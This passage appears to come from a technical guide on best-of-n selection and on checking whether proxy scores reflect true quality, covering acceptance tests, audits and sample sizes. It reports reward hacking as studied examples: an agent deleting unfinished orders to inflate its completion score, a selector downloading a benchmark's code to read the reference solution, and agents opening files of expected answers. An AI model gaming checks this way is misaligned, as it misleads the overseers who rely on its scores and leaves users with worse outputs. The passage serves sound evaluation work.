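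Wahi adds canary cases, whose reference answers are deliberately wrong so that no honest attempt should match them. If a system passes one, it may have had access to the answers. These cases take little work to add, but they detect only leaks, and a faulty test can cause a false alarm. They should not count towards the ordinary score, because that would reward wrong answers.

Limiting feedback reduces what the generator can learn about the test. Gallego calculates how many configurations a search would need to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the measured score overstates the true one by no more than a tenth of the score's range. A single program written without feedback would need about 150. A ten-round search that reveals only whether each new program beat the current best would need about 530. This is the same number needed to choose the best of 2,048 programs written in advance, because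 ten yes-or-no answers can lead the search along that many paths at most. With the full numerical feedback in his experiment, a search would need about 67,000 configurations, but the searches used about three.

These figures cover the worst case, so an ordinary search may overstate its score by far less. But they show why a small set of tests cannot provide both detailed feedback and a reliable final score. Withholding the details can slow the search, however, because a model told only that its program was no faster has no information about why, and may need many more attempts. A reasonable compromise is to give detailed feedback on one set of tests and keep another set, with no feedback, for choosing among the finished candidates.

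Telling the generator not to game the score takes almost no effort but achieves little by itself. The specification of Gallego's cryptographic task with the parameter d forbade programs from fixing d in advance. The winning program complied by reading d when it ran, but then checked whether it was 2.

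## Checking the selected outputs

An operator who has chosen a score, a selection rule and a number of candidates still needs to check that users get better outputs. The audit before use is for finding errors in the score. An acceptance test grades the finished system's outputs using a held-out measure of quality, meaning one that was not used to generate or select the candidates.

### The acceptance test

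1. Collect prompts like those the system will receive, leaving out any that helped to tune the score or n. Decide in advance what gain would justify the extra computation and what rate of exploits is tolerable.
2. For each prompt, draw one output in the ordinary way. Then draw a pool of candidates exactly as the system would, say 64.
3. Find the winners among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64 candidates. Also pick one of the first 4 at random, as a comparison for all three winners.
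4. Have judges grade these outputs on the held-out measure, without seeing the scores or knowing which outputs won.
5. For each n, report the winners' average proxy score, their average true quality and the share that are exploits.

With 200 prompts, this takes at most 1,000 grades. The random pick and the ordinary output should be equally good on average, because plain best-of-n leaves the generator unchanged. If they differ by more than chance would explain, something other than selection has changed, such as the prompt, which might now ask for varied answers. The difference in quality between the winner and the random pick is the effect of selection.

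The proxy score and true quality need separate columns because one can rise while the other falls, as in the earlier example with one exploit per 1,000 outputs.

The generator must not have access to the answers used in the held-out measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that passed all 47 test cases when they could open files containing the expected answers, but only 68.1% of them in a clean environment.

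A gain over random picks is easier to interpret next to the largest gain that was possible. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls this ratio recovery:

(winner − random pick) / (best candidate − random pick),

with each term an average of true quality. If random picks average 50, winners 60 and the best candidates 75, recovery is 40%. Finding the best candidate means grading the whole set, so recovery is practical only with small sets or automatic grades.

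Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference grades, which many developers would accept, but recovery was only 21%. Most of the variation in both the scores and the grades was between prompts, which doesn't help to choose among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs of answers were tied.

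On a separate set of pairs, recovery rose from 21% to 61% when the same judge compared the two answers directly. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the 61% figure. The reference grades may also be noisy, which would make the best candidate look better than it is and recovery look too low.

### Reading the winners

Inspectors looking for exploits should read winners rather than random outputs. In the example with one exploit per 1,000 outputs, 300 random outputs contain 0.3 exploits on average, and about three out of four samples of that size contain none. With 31 candidates per prompt, 300 winners contain about 9 exploits. Both samples take the same amount of reading, but the system has to generate 9,300 candidates to supply the winners.

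It helps to read each winner beside lower-scoring candidates for the same prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates this with a language model that looks for serious flaws found only in the higher-scoring answers. The instructions allow the model to return an empty list, so it doesn't have to invent a flaw.

Comparing winners across prompts can reveal a bias that looks harmless in any single case. *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets* describes a search for drugs that might block several bacterial proteins. The search used a docking score, which is a computed estimate of how tightly a molecule binds. The same few large drugs came near the top for unrelated proteins because molecules with more atoms scored better, while drugs already known to work ranked in the middle.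 Adding a few known good outputs to the candidates is therefore a useful check wherever such outputs exist.

Once inspectors suspect a feature of an output, they can remove it and score the output again. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) applies this idea to agents that process orders. The visible score is the share of orders on the agent's list that the agent has marked complete. In one example, two attempts both score 1.0, though each completes only three of six orders correctly. In the first, the agent made ordinary mistakes in the other three orders. In the second, it removed three unfinished orders from the list. Restoring those orders lowers the second score to 0.5, while the first attempt has nothing to restore and still scores 1.0.

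### How many outputs to grade

If inspectors find no exploits among m winners, the true exploit rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. This "rule of three" holds because, at a rate of 3/m, a sample of m winners would contain no exploits only about 5% of the time. For example, if inspectors find no exploits among 300 winners, the rate is probably below 1%.

The limit applies only to the value of n used to produce the selected outputs, because rare exploits are selected more often as n grows. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that a count of zero also depends on how thorough the search was. If inspectors recognise only half of the exploits they read, the limit doubles from 3/m to 6/m.

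Measuring a change in average quality usually takes more grades. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the comparison needs about

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent trials. For a rise from 50% to 55%, that is about 1,560 with selection and another 1,560 without it.

Using the same prompts in both arms reduces the number of prompts needed, because only prompts where the two outcomes differ carry information about the change. If the winner and the random pick differ in success on 20% of prompts, about 630 prompts are enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to McNemar's test for paired pass-or-fail results, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for paired grades. Several outputs for one prompt are not independent trials. *A Calibrated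 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Agents that select every action

An AI agent works in turns, issuing a command and reading the result in each one. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied selection at every turn. The generator proposed 4 or 8 commands, a second language model (the selector) chose the one it judged most likely to make genuine progress, and only that command ran.

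The evaluation used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, with four attempts per task. Automatic tests decided whether each attempt passed. The selector had no access to the test results when choosing commands, so the pass rate is a held-out measure. The table averages the results for two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Generator | No selection | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
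|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

Agents also needed 40% to 50% fewer turns, although the two models together produced 3.6 to 8.7 times as much text. All eight combinations of generator, selector and number of candidates had a higher pass rate than the same generator without selection. But each combination had only 356 attempts, so K2-Horizon's gain of 3 to 5 points is uncertain.

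The selectors were stronger models than the generators. Kimi-K3's own pass rate was about 88% in public tests with a different agent program, so letting it do the tasks alone would probably have worked better. The study doesn't show whether a selector no stronger than the generator would help.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the selected commands with random picks from the same candidates. The selectors favored commands that edited files or ran tests over commands that only read files. They also favored commands that installed packages, which raised the possibility that agents were fetching answers from outside.

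To check for shortcuts, the researchers had a language model audit all 2,300 passing attempts. It could search the task files, the reference solution and the full record of each attempt. It labelled 17 attempts as reward hacking. Of these, 4 were among the 430 attempts without selection (0.9%) and 13 were among the 1,870 with it (0.7%). Nine of the 13 came from selection among 4 candidates and four from selection among 8, so the rate did not grow with n.

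Counting every flagged attempt as a failure would lower each pass rate by less than 1 percentage point, so the shortcuts the audit found can't explain most of the gains. But 17 cases are too few to show that selection has no effect on hacking. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true hacking rate with selection could be from about a quarter to about three times the rate without it.

In one of the 17 cases, the selector itself chose the shortcut. It picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer. It then kept picking commands that downloaded the code and read the reference solution.

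A low rate of hacking also doesn't prove that the tests are sound. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), agents instructed to look for shortcuts passed 22% of 1,860 similar tasks without solving them. Rates vary widely between sets of tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports reward hacking in 57% of runs on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts.

### What a model-based audit can miss

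A language model can check thousands of selected outputs, but it misses some exploits. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested models on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained a hack. The best model's F1 score, which falls with both missed hacks and false alarms, was 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Hacks that depended on the meaning of the task were harder to detect than those visible in the form of the code. The sessions were synthetic, and newer models may do better. Comparison is easy to use in best-of-n because the losing candidates are already available.

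An auditor can also describe an exploit correctly without recognising it as one. In some of Kezendirane's scripted episodes, the agent added extra orders to its list and completed them, which raised the share of orders marked complete without advancing the required work. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described this correctly, but flagged none of the first 5 episodes and none of 25 later ones, even when its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. A smaller model flagged all 25, but its explanations described actions that had not happened. This is a small study of one artificial task, but it suggests reading an auditor's descriptions as well as its verdicts. For known exploits, a simple rule may work better than a model. Two such rules caught every known exploit in the study, with at most one false alarm in each experiment.

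Adding a second model as auditor may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that model judges often agreed more with one another than with human graders and tended to be wrong in the same places. Bhandari and colleagues' auditor was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of their two selectors, so it may have missed shortcuts that this selector also accepted.

If people grade a sample of the same winners, the operator can correct the auditor's count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why the uncorrected rate is usually biased. The standard correction is

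true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose the auditor flags 8% of winners, detects 60% of exploits and wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs. Correcting for the auditor's errors gives an estimated exploit rate of (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or about 10%. The correction can't account for a new kind of exploit that the auditor never detects and that is absent from the human-graded sample.

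### From results to a diagnosis

The first three columns of this table describe the winners as n grows.

| Proxy score | True quality | Exploits | Likely cause | What to revisit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rare | Selection works | Nothing, though a larger n may be worth its cost |
| Rises | Levels off | Rare | Noisy score, or no better candidates to find | The score or the generator |
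| Rises | Rises, then falls | More common at larger n | Rare exploits | Lower n first, then audit and correct the score |
| Rises | Below random picks even at small n | Common | Common exploit, or a score that favours poor outputs | Replace the score |
| Rises | Falls | None found | Unrecognised exploits, or a missing criterion | The inspection, then the criteria and how they combine |
| Hardly rises | Hardly rises | Rare | Ties, or candidates that are much alike | A finer scale, direct comparisons or more varied candidates |
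| Rises | Lower than in an earlier test at the same n | More common than before, even in random picks | The generator has adapted to the score | A separate score for selection, and a new estimate of n |

When quality levels off, recovery can distinguish between the two likely causes. If the best candidate in each set is much better than the selected one, the score is failing to rank the best candidate first. If the best candidate is hardly better, a more accurate score would help little, and the operator needs a better generator. Diagnosing easy and hard prompts separately is also worthwhile.

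### Using the held-out measure again

Each time an operator uses the held-out measure to choose between versions of the system, the measure becomes more like another selection score, and the winner's curse applies to it. If 16 versions are equally good and each measured average has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will typically appear about 3.5 points better than it is.

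Later versions usually depend on earlier results, which makes the problem worse. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that reusing data this way can easily lead to overfitting, and gives a method for reusing it safely.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for how many prompts a strict guarantee requires. Under these formulas, a developer who fixes 20 versions in advance can measure all their success rates to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence overall, using one set of about 1,340 prompts. If each version depends on the results of the one before, testing each on fresh prompts takes about 26,700 prompts in total.

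Reusing a test set often does less harm in ordinary practice than in the worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers built new test sets for well-known image-recognition benchmarks after years of heavy use. Models generally scored lower on the new sets, but the researchers found little or no sign that repeated testing was the reason. This is less reassuring for an operator who has a few hundred prompts and an automatic search that tries hundreds of versions.

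The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using each old one for development after a round of testing. So if an acceptance test leads to changes, the next test needs new prompts. A system already in use receives new prompts all the time, so the operator can regularly grade a fresh sample of the selected outputs. This may also reveal exploits that were absent when the system was first tested.
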